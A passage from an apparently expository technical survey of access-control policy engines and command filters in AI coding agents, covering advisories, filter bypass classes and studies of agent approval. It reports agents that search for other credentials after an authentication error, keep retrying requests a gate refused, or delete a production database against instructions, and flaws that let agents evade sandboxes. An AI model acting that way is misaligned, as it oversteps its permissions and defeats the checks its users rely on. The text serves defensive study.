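| A student reads the exam | Yes | No | Allow |
| A student reads the answers | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| A teaching assistant reads the answers | Yes | No | Allow |
| A student changes the exam | No | No | Deny |

The last request fails by default because no rule covers changing files. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The second request fails because an explicit denial takes precedence, which lets an administrator set a limit that no later allow rule can override. The drawback is that the administrator has to change the deny rule itself to make an exception, such as letting one student see the answers.

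Default denial is weaker than explicit denial when several policies apply. AWS (2025) explains that an administrator can cap a user's permissions with a *permissions boundary*. If a file's own policy grants access directly to a user in the same account, the boundary blocks that access only with an explicit denial. AWS also exempts the account's root user from default denial.

Other engines leave these choices to the policy's author. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, uses a general-purpose rule language, Rego, which has no built-in notion of "allow" or "deny". An author who wants to deny requests by default, or to let denials override approvals, has to write that into the rules.

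### A route that misses the engine

A policy engine can deny only the requests it receives. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual arrangement with an application for shared to-do lists. Each function that handles a request calls the engine and stops if the answer is "deny". This call replaces several lines of permission logic with one, but developers still have to remember to include it in each new function. A function without the call works normally for legitimate users, so ordinary use won't reveal the mistake.

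Exceptions can have the same effect. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories filed against it between January and April 2026. Of the advisories it examines closely, ten concern incoming messages that OpenClaw accepted without verifying the cryptographic signature that identifies the sending platform. Often the code made an exception for messages from the same machine or through a proxy, which effectively turned the check off in real deployments. One exception was a documented option, described only as "less secure". The developers fixed these flaws by verifying every message and removing the exception.

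Checking requests at a gateway is safer than calling the policy engine separately in each function, because new functions get the check automatically. But the gateway may not have enough information about the application's data to make detailed decisions, and it offers no protection if callers can reach the service behind it directly.

### Rules that rely on a name the requester can change

OpenClaw's operators can list the people whose messages it should act on. OpenClaw checked senders against this list using names that users could change, which caused the flaws described in thirteen advisories covering Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, iMessage and other services.

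Nextcloud Talk gives each account a permanent ID and lets its owner choose a display name. OpenClaw accepted a user if either one matched an entry on its allowlist. If an operator listed "ana", meaning the account with that ID, anyone who changed their display name to "ana" could also give the agent instructions. The list was correct and OpenClaw checked it every time, but users could choose the display name it checked.

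If a Telegram user gives up a username, somebody else can claim it and get any permission attached to it, even without trying to impersonate the previous owner.

The fix removed name matching and kept only the fixed identifiers. For Nextcloud Talk, the developers removed the display name from the function that checks the list, so any remaining code that depends on a name match no longer compiles. For Telegram, they kept a test that had confirmed username matching worked, but reversed its expected result.

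Fixed identifiers are harder for people to read and check, and simply removing name matching would have locked out everyone an operator had listed by username. The developers therefore added a tool that looks up the numeric Telegram ID behind each listed username and replaces the username with it. This preserves legitimate access, but the tool can only find the current holder of a username. If someone else had already taken over the username, the tool would make that person's access permanent, so operators should review the converted list.

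Suwansathit and colleagues blame the project's structure more than individual carelessness, since each messaging service had its own code and its own way of determining identity. They argue that one shared function would have prevented all thirteen flaws, but that is true only if its author had chosen the fixed identifier. Otherwise every service would have had the flaw, though a single change would also have fixed it everywhere. The thirteen flaws come from 35 messaging advisories that the study examined in detail. By April, OpenClaw had 119 messaging advisories, so there may be more flaws of the same kind.

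The same test applies to any attribute in a rule. In the to-do application, one rule lets users do anything to a list they own. This is safe because the application sets the owner field when it creates the list. If users could set that field, they could give themselves access.

### When an attribute is missing

A rule may depend on a fact that the request doesn't include. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an ordinary condition is false if its attribute is missing, but a negated condition is true. Suppose a rule depends on the caller's network and the request does not specify one:

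| Rule | Condition | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Allow if the network is the campus network | False | Grants nothing |
| Allow if the network is not the guest network | True | Grants access |
| Deny if the network is the guest network | False | Blocks nothing |
| Deny if the network is not the campus network | True | Blocks access |

The two rules about the guest network are denylists that block only the bad value, so a request with no value passes. The rules about the campus network fail safely, but they also reject legitimate callers whose network the engine can't determine.

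Conditions on sets of values are easier to get wrong. AWS has an operator that requires every value in the request to appear on a list. The condition is also true if the request contains no values, because none is missing from the list. Backes and colleagues show two nearly identical policies for a message queue, both apparently meant to accept messages from a single source. The policy with an ordinary comparison does this, but the one with the set operator lets anyone send messages, because a request that names no source satisfies it. AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* warns against using set operators on attributes that can have only one value, and recommends adding an explicit check that the attribute exists.

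Cedar, Amazon's newer policy language, treats reading a missing attribute as an error. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. This is safe when the policy grants access, but ignoring a prohibition can let a forbidden request through. For example, if a rule forbids reading files marked confidential and a file lacks the confidentiality attribute, the engine ignores the rule, and another rule may grant access.

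To prevent this, Cedar has a validator that checks policies against a *schema*, which describes the attributes of each kind of object. The validator rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing whether it is present, so policy writers have to decide what a missing value should mean. But validation is optional, and it helps only if the application's data matches the schema.

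### A policy that does what it says

The allow rule in the university's policy covers everyone and every file in the course directory. Students cannot read the answers, but a stranger can read them, and the class roster too if it is in the directory. The engine receives the right facts and applies the rules correctly, but whoever wrote the policy probably thought only about students and teaching assistants.

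A reviewer could notice the word "everyone" in a policy, and some AWS customers wrote tools that search for such wildcards. These tools are unsound because they don't account for how rules interact. They may flag a wildcard that other conditions make harmless, or miss a policy that grants dangerous access in a form they don't search for. There are far too many possible requests to test them all.

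### Zelkova

Amazon's Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, analyses all possible requests at once by translating policies into logic. Let p be the person asking and r the resource, and consider only requests to read. The university's policy becomes:

Y = (r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = answers)

A narrower policy would let students read the exam and teaching assistants read the exam and the answers:

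X = (p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Zelkova gives such formulas to *SMT solvers*, programs that try to find values that make a formula true or to prove that none exist. No values satisfy X ∧ ¬Y, so Y allows everything that X allows. But a stranger's request to read the roster satisfies Y ∧ ¬X, so Y is more permissive. If the university intended X, this comparison reveals the mistake in Y.

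A customer can use the same method to check whether a policy stays within an upper limit they set, such as "nobody may read these files from outside the university's network". Zelkova also has built-in checks, including one for whether a storage area is open to the public. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it cannot handle part of a policy or runs out of time. The general problem is computationally hard, but in a sample of one million questions from real use, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. AWS services were calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

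These answers are reliable as long as the formulas match how AWS's engine behaves. Backes and colleagues define the formulas in detail but do not report a proof that the engine's code follows them.

Someone also has to specify what the policy should allow. For public access, Amazon's engineers did this once for all customers. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes their definition, under which a policy is public if it grants access beyond a limited set of trusted accounts, networks or users. For other questions, *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes Amazon's Access Analyzer, a tool that works out what a policy allows so that the customer can confirm which findings are intended. This requires much less skill than writing a specification, but if a customer approves unintended access without understanding the finding, the mistake stays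 in the policy.

### Cedar

Amazon built Zelkova to analyze policies in AWS's existing language, which was already in wide use. It designed the Cedar policy language to be easier to analyze, with no general loops and only limited ways to search data or match text. Rego can express more, but it is based on a family of languages for which no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Like Cedar, a small grammar for shell commands limits what users can express in order to make analysis easier.

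Cutler and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that:

- a request fails if any prohibition applies to it
- a request fails if no permission applies to it
- the engine can skip policies it considers irrelevant without changing the decision
- a policy that passes validation won't cause certain errors, such as reading a nonexistent attribute, if the data matches the schema

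The proofs cover the model, but applications use a separate engine written in Rust. The team checks that the two give the same answers by running both on randomly generated policies and requests. This testing has found nearly two dozen bugs, and writing the proofs revealed several more.

Cedar also has an analyser that can compare two sets of policies. In one example, a developer merges two rules, one that lets everyone create and view their own lists and one that stops interns from creating lists. The merged rule accidentally stops interns from viewing their lists too, and the analyser finds an intern's request that the old rules allowed and the new one refuses. Analyses like this took an average of 75.1 milliseconds across three sample applications. Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that the analyser's translation into logic is sound and complete, but had not yet finished the computer-checked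 proof.

In the same applications, Cedar made decisions 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA, another open-source engine, and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, and they ran OpenFGA with an in-memory store that its developers intend mainly for debugging. The difference may matter little in practice, since Rego's median time in one application stayed under a millisecond, rising from 76 to 676 microseconds as the data grew, while Cedar took 4 to 5 microseconds.

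### What a proof about the rules leaves out

Zelkova and Cedar's analyser reason about descriptions of requests, which the enforcement point sends to the policy engine. A proof can show that the engine approves a description only if the policy permits a request of that description. For the whole system to be sound, the enforcement point must also submit every request, describe it accurately, and enforce the engine's decision. The rules don't contain these conditions, so analysing the rules cannot establish that they hold.

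The Kubernetes flaw CVE-2021-25735 shows how a correct rule can fail when it receives false information. Administrators can add their own checks to admission control, and the Kubernetes server sends each check the old and new versions of an object that somebody wants to change. For example, a check could protect a label that marks a machine as holding payroll data by comparing the two versions and refusing the request if the label has changed.

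For nodes, the machines that run Kubernetes workloads, the server filled some of the old version's fields with values from the new one. ariellima (2021), in *Node Validation Admission does not observe all oldObject fields*, reported that the affected fields included labels. The old and new labels would therefore match, and the check would approve the change. Allclair (2021), in *CVE-2021-25735*, announced corrected releases for the three affected version series. The flaw affected only checks on nodes that relied on the old values, and the Kubernetes team rated it medium. The mistake was in the server, so administrators did not have to rewrite their rules.

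Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, had a related flaw in 2026. Its background service can ask an authorization plugin to approve each API request. Docker's *CVE-2026-34040* explains that the service could forward a request without its body, so a plugin might allow a request it would have refused if it had seen the body. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026), the flaw arose with oversized bodies and came from an incomplete fix for a 2024 flaw. Docker considered exploitation unlikely. A policy engine that receives the complete body can still make the wrong decision if it parses the JSON differently from the service.

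Developers can test the enforcement point by sending forbidden requests through every route and confirming that each one fails. They can also make it refuse any request it cannot fully describe to the policy engine. That would block some legitimate requests, such as large uploads, unless the engine can evaluate them without their contents.

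## The record of command filters in AI agents

In a coding agent, one program usually serves as both the policy engine and the enforcement point. The language model proposes a command, and this program compares it with the user's rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. The documentation for two such agents, Claude Code and Codex, describes how their rules work and some of what the rules cannot do.

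### Claude Code's permission rules

Claude Code has three kinds of rule for shell commands. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks them in that order, and the first match decides. A more specific rule gets no priority. Suppose a user writes these two:

```
deny    Bash(wc *)
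allow   Bash(wc -l notes/april.txt)
```

Claude Code does not count the lines in april.txt because the deny rule matches first. To make an exception, the user has to narrow the deny rule itself, as with an explicit denial in AWS.

Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. However, if neither an organization's managed settings nor an organization login applies, a user-installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

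In Claude Code's command rules, an asterisk matches any text, including spaces, as it does in sudo. Before comparing a line with the rules, Claude Code splits it at seven kinds of separator, including the newline that phf missed. Each part then needs permission from an allow rule or a built-in list of read-only commands, which includes `wc`. If any part matches a deny rule, even inside a loop or a command substitution, Claude Code blocks the whole line. In its manual mode, it asks the user about any command that it cannot fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters.

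If the user permanently approves a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. The user then doesn't have to approve the same long command repeatedly, but each part may run in combinations the user has never seen.

Claude Code often applies a stricter test to allow rules than to deny rules. If a requested file is a link, an allow rule must match both the link and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them. When a file tool opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place, which narrows the gap between time of check and time of use.

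The documentation also covers argument injection through file names. If a program has options that can write files or run code, Claude Code asks the user before running it with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell might replace the wildcard with a file name that the program reads as an option. `wc -l src/*.py` runs without a prompt because `wc` has no such options.

Anthropic warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "are fragile". In its example, a rule meant to limit a download program to one website misses requests that put an option before the address, use HTTPS or store the address in a variable. When an allow rule misses a request, the result is usually an extra permission prompt, but when a deny rule misses one, the user's other rules and the permission mode determine whether it runs.

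Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a file applies to Claude's own file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however a command is written.

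Deny and ask rules can also match a named parameter of a tool other than the shell, but allow rules can't, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. If a call leaves the parameter out, the rule doesn't match and the call passes, just as a request with no network passed the university's rule against the guest network.

Claude Code's command filter is still changing. It began checking files that a command reads through redirection in version 2.1.257. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule that named a directory through a link did not cover the same directory under its real path. Users who wrote rules before these changes may have had less protection than they thought.

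### Codex's rules

Codex compares its rules with argument vectors instead of text. OpenAI's *Rules*, which in May 2026 still described the feature as experimental, explains the format. A rule for counting lines could look like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["wc", "-l"],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["wc -l notes/april.txt"],
    not_match = ["wc -w notes/april.txt"],
)
```

The pattern specifies only the first strings of the vector, so this rule allows `wc` to count the lines in any file. Each position in the pattern can hold one string or a choice of several. Codex tests the examples under `match` and `not_match` when it loads the rule, so the author can catch some mistakes before the rule takes effect.

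The possible decisions are "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden", and the strictest one wins if several rules match.

Agents often start a shell and give it a whole script as one string, so Codex has to do some parsing. It splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. For example, it divides `wc -l april.txt && date` into two argument vectors, checks each against its rules, and applies the stricter decision to the whole line. If the script contains a wildcard, a variable, a redirection, a substitution or a loop, Codex treats it as a single argument to the shell, so a rule that allows `wc -l` no longer applies.

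This is the small-sublanguage approach, and it loses some convenience. For example, `wc -l notes/*.txt` is harmless, but Codex won't split it because the sublanguage excludes the wildcard.

Codex's rules control which commands may run outside its sandbox. An overly broad allow rule therefore removes both the sandbox and the approval prompt. Codex may suggest a rule when it asks for approval, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggestion carefully. Many probably will not, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command.

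| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule is compared with | The text of each command | The start of the argument vector |
| If several rules match | The strictest decision wins | The strictest decision wins |
| A line with several commands | Splits it and judges every part | Splits it only if the script is simple |
| A line it cannot analyse | Asks the user, in manual mode | Treats it as one run of the shell |
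| Effect of an allow rule | No prompt | No prompt and no sandbox |

### OpenClaw's command policy

OpenClaw has a much longer public record of failures. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted its 470 advisories, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, by the part of the system that was at fault. They compared the result with a snapshot of 190 advisories from February:

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
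|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the components | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Everything else | 12 (6.3%) | 45 (9.6%) |

The command policy fell from first to third in number of advisories only because researchers reported flaws elsewhere faster. It still gained 31 advisories in about two months, so its smaller share is not evidence that the filter improved.

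Suwansathit and colleagues examined three of the command-policy flaws closely. OpenClaw's developers had treated them as separate bugs and patched them between 22 and 24 February. In the first, the checker parsed a line differently from the shell and missed a nested command. In the second, an approved program could act as many different programs, including a shell, so a lasting approval covered far more than the operator had seen. In the third, as in rssh in 2012, a filter blocked one form of an option but not another form that the program also accepted.

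Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to one assumption, that a checker can identify a command from its text. They argue that the checker has to interpret the command the same way the shell and the program will, and reject what it cannot parse. A longer denylist, they argue, would not help. Alternatively, OpenClaw could run allowlisted commands from an argument vector, without a shell.

The last suggestion would have prevented the first flaw but not the other two, because even without a shell, a program interprets its own options and can start other programs. The diagnosis fits these three cases well, but they are a small sample of the 77.

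Together, three flaws in OpenClaw's gateway and the component that runs commands let a model's tool call lead to arbitrary commands on the host machine, although the maintainers rated each flaw moderate or high on its own. The last step worked because a caller who could run commands could also rewrite the list of approved ones. The developers removed callers' access to the function that rewrites the list.

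### Old failure classes in new advisories

Other OpenClaw advisories also describe kinds of failure already seen in older systems. GitLab's *GHSA-5f9p-f3w2-fwch* (2026) describes a parsing mismatch in the macOS companion app, then in beta, that let chained commands pass the allowlist. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25103*, the repaired app checks each command in a chain separately and rejects substitutions it cannot parse safely.

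GitLab's *GHSA-g75x-8qqm-2vxp* (2026) describes how the search path could resolve an approved name to an attacker's program. GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026) concerns allowed programs that can run other code. OpenClaw applied permissive default rules to any listed program without its own rules, even an interpreter. This flaw mattered only if an operator had listed an interpreter.

GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp*, published on 18 February 2026, describes a flaw in how OpenClaw checked commands. OpenClaw checked a command's words before passing the command to a shell, which then expanded them. A program that was supposed to read only its standard input could therefore open files. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.14.

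GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) described a flaw of the same class on 2 July. It affected commands that OpenClaw ran on a paired Linux or similar machine, and was fixed in version 2026.5.18. Neither advisory explains whether the first repair missed this route or a later change reopened it. The design still checked one form of the command and ran another, so each execution route needed its own protection against that mismatch.

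An advisory from June describes a simpler failure in OpenClaw, which let operators add a pattern to an allowlist entry to restrict the program's arguments. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53853* (2026), releases before 2026.5.12 ignored these patterns on Linux and macOS and allowed the program with any arguments. Corgea's *OpenClaw* adds that the Windows version applied the patterns, and that the tool's description had told users they were in force.

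Testing one forbidden command on each platform would have exposed this flaw, which ordinary use would not reveal because every legitimate command still worked. The advisory describes OpenClaw's approvals as "best-effort guardrails" that don't try to model everything a command may do. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own rules, but an operator who wrote a narrow pattern could reasonably have expected OpenClaw to compare it with the arguments.

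### Sorting by type of weakness

A classification from October 2026 uses different evidence. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, studied reports about OpenClaw on Reddit and GitHub instead of advisories. They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security matters, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. They then matched each report to MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, giving a report several labels if it described several weaknesses. This produced 521 labels of 59 types, which they grouped into eight categories:

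| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resource use | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

Two annotators coded the reports, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two agreed exactly on about 95% of the posts and 97% of the issues, so the labels are fairly consistent. A label means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness, because Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit it.

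The table has no category for command filters, so it can't be compared with the advisory counts to measure them. A flaw in a filter can fall under access, injection, execution or even monitoring, depending on how it is labelled. GitLab's record of the February expansion flaw lists only operating-system command injection, while the July record adds data exposure and improper access control. GitLab lists the ignored argument patterns under incorrect authorization and protection mechanism failure. Protection mechanism failure is the most frequent type in Akhond and colleagues' monitoring category, although the flaw had nothing to do with logs or alerts.

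The two sources also differ in detail. Reddit posts supplied 329 of the 521 labels, and they often describe how someone set up OpenClaw but do not identify a fault in the code. The high share of access labels therefore reflects exposed installations and broad permissions as well as programming mistakes.

### Other agents in September and October 2026

Similar flaws affected other agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, reviews five security notices published between 13 and 16 October:

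| Product | Class and cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Parser differential: the checker missed a command that Bash would run | Released on 12 September |
| Roo Code | Parser differential: the checker removed too much of the line before comparing it with the list | None, because the project ended in May |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | Configuration: an untrusted project's settings could run code | Version 26.8.3 |
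| Z.ai ZCode | Configuration: it connected to tool servers listed in a project without asking | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | Argument injection: it passed on a session ID unchecked | Released on 17 July |

Cornelißen points out that Junie and ZCode had no approval step at that point, rather than one that failed, so these were failures of complete mediation.

The flaw in the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, affected only applications that accepted a session ID from an untrusted source. According to Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026), the command-line program treated an ID beginning with a hyphen as an option. The kit had passed the ID as a plain value, the same mistake telnetd made with user names.

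In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws through which a repository's Git configuration could make seven coding agents run commands. Four had no patch at publication. NVD's *CVE-2026-67623 Detail* describes a flaw of this kind in Mistral Vibe, which applied the repository's settings when it ran Git for its own purposes. Because the agent started Git itself, the user did not need to approve a command. Version 2.23.3 fixed the flaw.

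In other cases, an approved name came to refer to something else. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a repository's owner could replace a plugin that users of four agents had pinned to a particular version. In July, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) had described a flaw involving symbolic links. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) reported that Claude Code's file tools run outside the sandbox that confines its shell commands, and that before version 2.1.251, code inside that sandbox could redirect a file edit on macOS.

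Snowflake's Cortex Code incorrectly checked lines containing several commands. Vulners' *CVE-2026-6442* records that, before version 1.0.25, later commands in a line could run outside the sandbox.

A better command parser would not have prevented some flaws, because they did not involve how the agent compared commands with rules. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious tool server run code when a developer signed in to it. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports a patched flaw in which a protective setting lacked its own approval check.

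### Exploitation and comparisons between products

An advisory establishes that a flaw existed, and usually which versions had it, but not how often anyone exploited it. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The advisory counts for OpenClaw mix flaws that attackers may have used with flaws that only a researcher ever triggered. Severity scores rate possible harm, not actual use. The February expansion flaw scored 5.7 out of 10 and the July one 7.1, but neither score accounts for how many installations had the settings that made the flaw exploitable. The February flaw did not affect OpenClaw's default settings.

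Advisory counts also depend on how closely people examine a project. OpenClaw's code is public, and within weeks of its relaunch the project had gained more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects that interest them. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and more researchers then joined in. Suwansathit and colleagues call OpenClaw an unusually visible target that did not yet have a mature process for handling reports. An agent with fewer advisories may have a better filter, or fewer people may have examined it.

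Vendors also differ in what they count as a vulnerability. Cursor's developers took three days to fix a flaw that let a repository run commands before the user had decided to trust it, then closed the report as informative, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*. Another company might have issued an advisory for the same flaw. Counts also depend on how flaws are grouped. OpenClaw's three February flaws have separate advisories, but they could be counted as one if a reader accepts that they share a cause.

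Counting flaws by month of publication can also mislead. It would place the session-ID flaw in October, when Anthropic published the notice, although Anthropic had fixed it in July. Roo Code will receive no more fixes, but its record may still look better if researchers lose interest in it.

A fair comparison of products would require giving each agent's checker the same commands, under equivalent rules, and recording what actually ran. Akhavani and colleagues' study of web application firewalls could serve as a model. The test should also include ordinary commands, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

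## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

A coding agent in a terminal is in much the same position as ana with her sudo rules. Its approved commands are run by ordinary shells and programs, which behave the same way no matter who wrote the command. For example, `wc` treats a file name beginning with a hyphen as an option whether ana or a language model supplied it. The old failures and their fixes therefore carry over to agents.

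The comparison is weaker when it comes to who proposes the commands. Ana has a few known jobs, and an administrator can list the commands they need. An agent composes new commands for each task, sometimes hundreds in a session, and whoever sets it up rarely knows in advance which tools it will need. Unlike ana, who acts on her own intentions, an agent may follow a prompt injection in a file that the user only asked it to summarize. If sudo refuses ana's command, she will probably ask the administrator, while an agent may try something else.

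### Retrying without hostile intent

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection hijacks it, or it pursues a goal of its own. At the time, Anthropic did not see the last of these in practice.

Overeagerness doesn't fit neatly under honest mistakes, hostile users or hostile input. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and, trying to finish the user's task, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, as an intruder would.

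*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial, and that users often want this, for example when the agent can finish without the sensitive file. Agents vary in how persistent they are. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and one of them made all the requests that the gate refused. In one run, it made seven such requests before reporting that the action needed confirmation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also records some agents continuing after a refusal and others stopping to tell the user.

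The wording of a refusal may affect how an agent responds. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a bare "denied" encourages workarounds. It recommends a message that names who refused, confirms that the action did not happen and, for firm rules, forbids workarounds, though it concedes that such a message cannot prevent them. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, lets the user choose whether a refused agent asks for permission or looks for a way to proceed without the resource.

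### What volume does to a small error rate

Suppose that one in every thousand commands an agent proposes has a forbidden effect and still gets past the checker, a wrongful-approval rate of 0.1%. If the commands are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval among n commands is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Commands | Chance of at least one wrongful approval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
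| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

Someone who types ten commands a day takes 100 days to reach 1,000, but an agent may run that many in a few long sessions. To keep the chance of at least one failure below 1% over 1,000 commands, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100,000 commands.

How often forbidden actions get through depends on how often the agent proposes them and how often the checker misses them. Anthropic found that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. If one command in a thousand were such an action, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 16% over 1,000 commands and 82% over 10,000. The one-in-a-thousand frequency is an assumption, and 52 actions is a small sample. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls.

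Real commands are not independent, because a rule-based checker gives the same answer to the same command in the same state. If 1,000 commands are 50 different ones repeated 20 times each, the chance of any wrongful approval falls to about 5%, but a command wrongly approved once would be approved all 20 times.

Filters are less effective against an agent that adapts. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the ways to produce some forbidden effect. One attempt chosen at random gets through 10% of the time, but an agent that keeps trying different ways will eventually find one that works. Any gap is then enough, and Chen and Lin found one in at least 69% of real agent denylists for each file operation they examined. An attacker can also search for gaps beforehand on their own copy of the agent, so the victim's log may show no refusals.

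Ending the agent's turn after several refusals limits its search for a way around the filter, but it also stops the agent from trying legitimate alternatives. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists the right number of refusals as an open question.

### How much human approval adds

Many filters send doubtful commands to the user, which makes the user part of the check. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier article, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Experience may not make people less watchful overall, though. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

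Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan describes what will happen, while a permission prompt usually shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear how the command would affect files.

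Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers also shows that human approval can add little to an automated check. The testers refused 143 dangerous commands and auto mode's classifier blocked 937, but the testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

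Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Prompting people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote standing rules. The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. This group chose "ask" for 114 of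 its 140 rules, and its members had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Yan's figures also imply that people approving each action blocked about 6 points more overreach than automated review did, the reverse of Anthropic's result. With only 18 prompts, they had little time to tire.

Another approach is to limit what each approval grants, because people click without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The paper proposes a system that limits each permanent approval to certain resources instead of the whole tool. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that even careful approval protects only against the effects the approver is asked about. In its simulations, flooding the approver with prompts always worked when the number of prompts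 was unlimited, and worked 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited.

### Constraints in code and requests in prompts

A developer can also write a policy into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which an agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Suitable access control on the database would have blocked the deletion regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

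In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply. They found 5,017 constraints on those calls, 78% of which the programs enforced in code. But 67% of the constraints on the prompt itself were only requests to the model that the program never verified. Across all the calls, 268 of the unverified requests concerned simple matters of form, such as the length of a list, which code could have checked.

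Weng and colleagues then tested whether the constraints were adequate. They used one language model to infer, from a description that left out the code, which constraints each call needed, and another to extract the constraints that were present. Human reviewers checked the results. Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every constraint they needed.

That standard is strict because a single omission counts as a failure, and Weng and colleagues judged only 17% of the omissions technically exploitable. Among the omissions where the missing constraint would have mattered, they identified 60 distinct mechanisms and triggered 38 of them in tests. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and completely blocked 23 of the mechanisms.

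Of the model outputs that could steer the program or run as code, 73% took effect without being shown to anyone first, so a person would often have had no chance to intervene.

### Defences that do not rely on attention

| Defence | What it depends on | Work it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
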